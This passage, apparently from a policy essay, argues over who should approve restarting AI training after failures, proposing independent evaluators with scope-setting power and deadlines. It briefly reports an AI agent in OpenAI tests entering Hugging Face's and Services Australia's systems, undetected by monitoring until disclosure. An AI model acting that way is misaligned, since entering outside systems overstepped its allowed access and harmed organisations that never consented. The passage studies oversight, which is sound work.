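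OpenAI's own record supports the opposing case. In June, its staff looked at a warning and let the test continue, and in July its monitoring did not reveal the attack until after Hugging Face had disclosed it. People inside a company may also find it hard to judge a delay fairly when competitors are still training their models. Sharma and Pursiainen's framework requires a person to approve restoring a service after a serious failure. Somebody at OpenAI presumably did, but that person worked for the organisation that had failed. No regulator had to approve OpenAI's return to training, whereas Cruise needed the California DMV's permission to put its cars back on the road.

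The critics' argument is stronger where the risk falls on outsiders. Hugging Face and Services Australia had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and neither could have stopped the next one. But requiring a government to approve every training run would be slow, and officials could easily approve runs they did not understand. A narrower check would fit the evidence better. After an agent enters another organisation's system, the company could publish its conditions for restarting, and an independent evaluator could confirm the specific repairs before the same kind of work resumes. This seems feasible, since METR and Redwood had already found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

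Such an evaluator would need the power to choose what to examine, since a company that sets the scope can leave out the most embarrassing weeks. It would also need a deadline, perhaps two weeks, so that the check does not become an indefinite ban. Australia plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently and penalise companies, and legislation is due in 2027. It has not said whether the regulator could prevent a restart, and a company that trains its models in California could challenge the regulator's right to do so.
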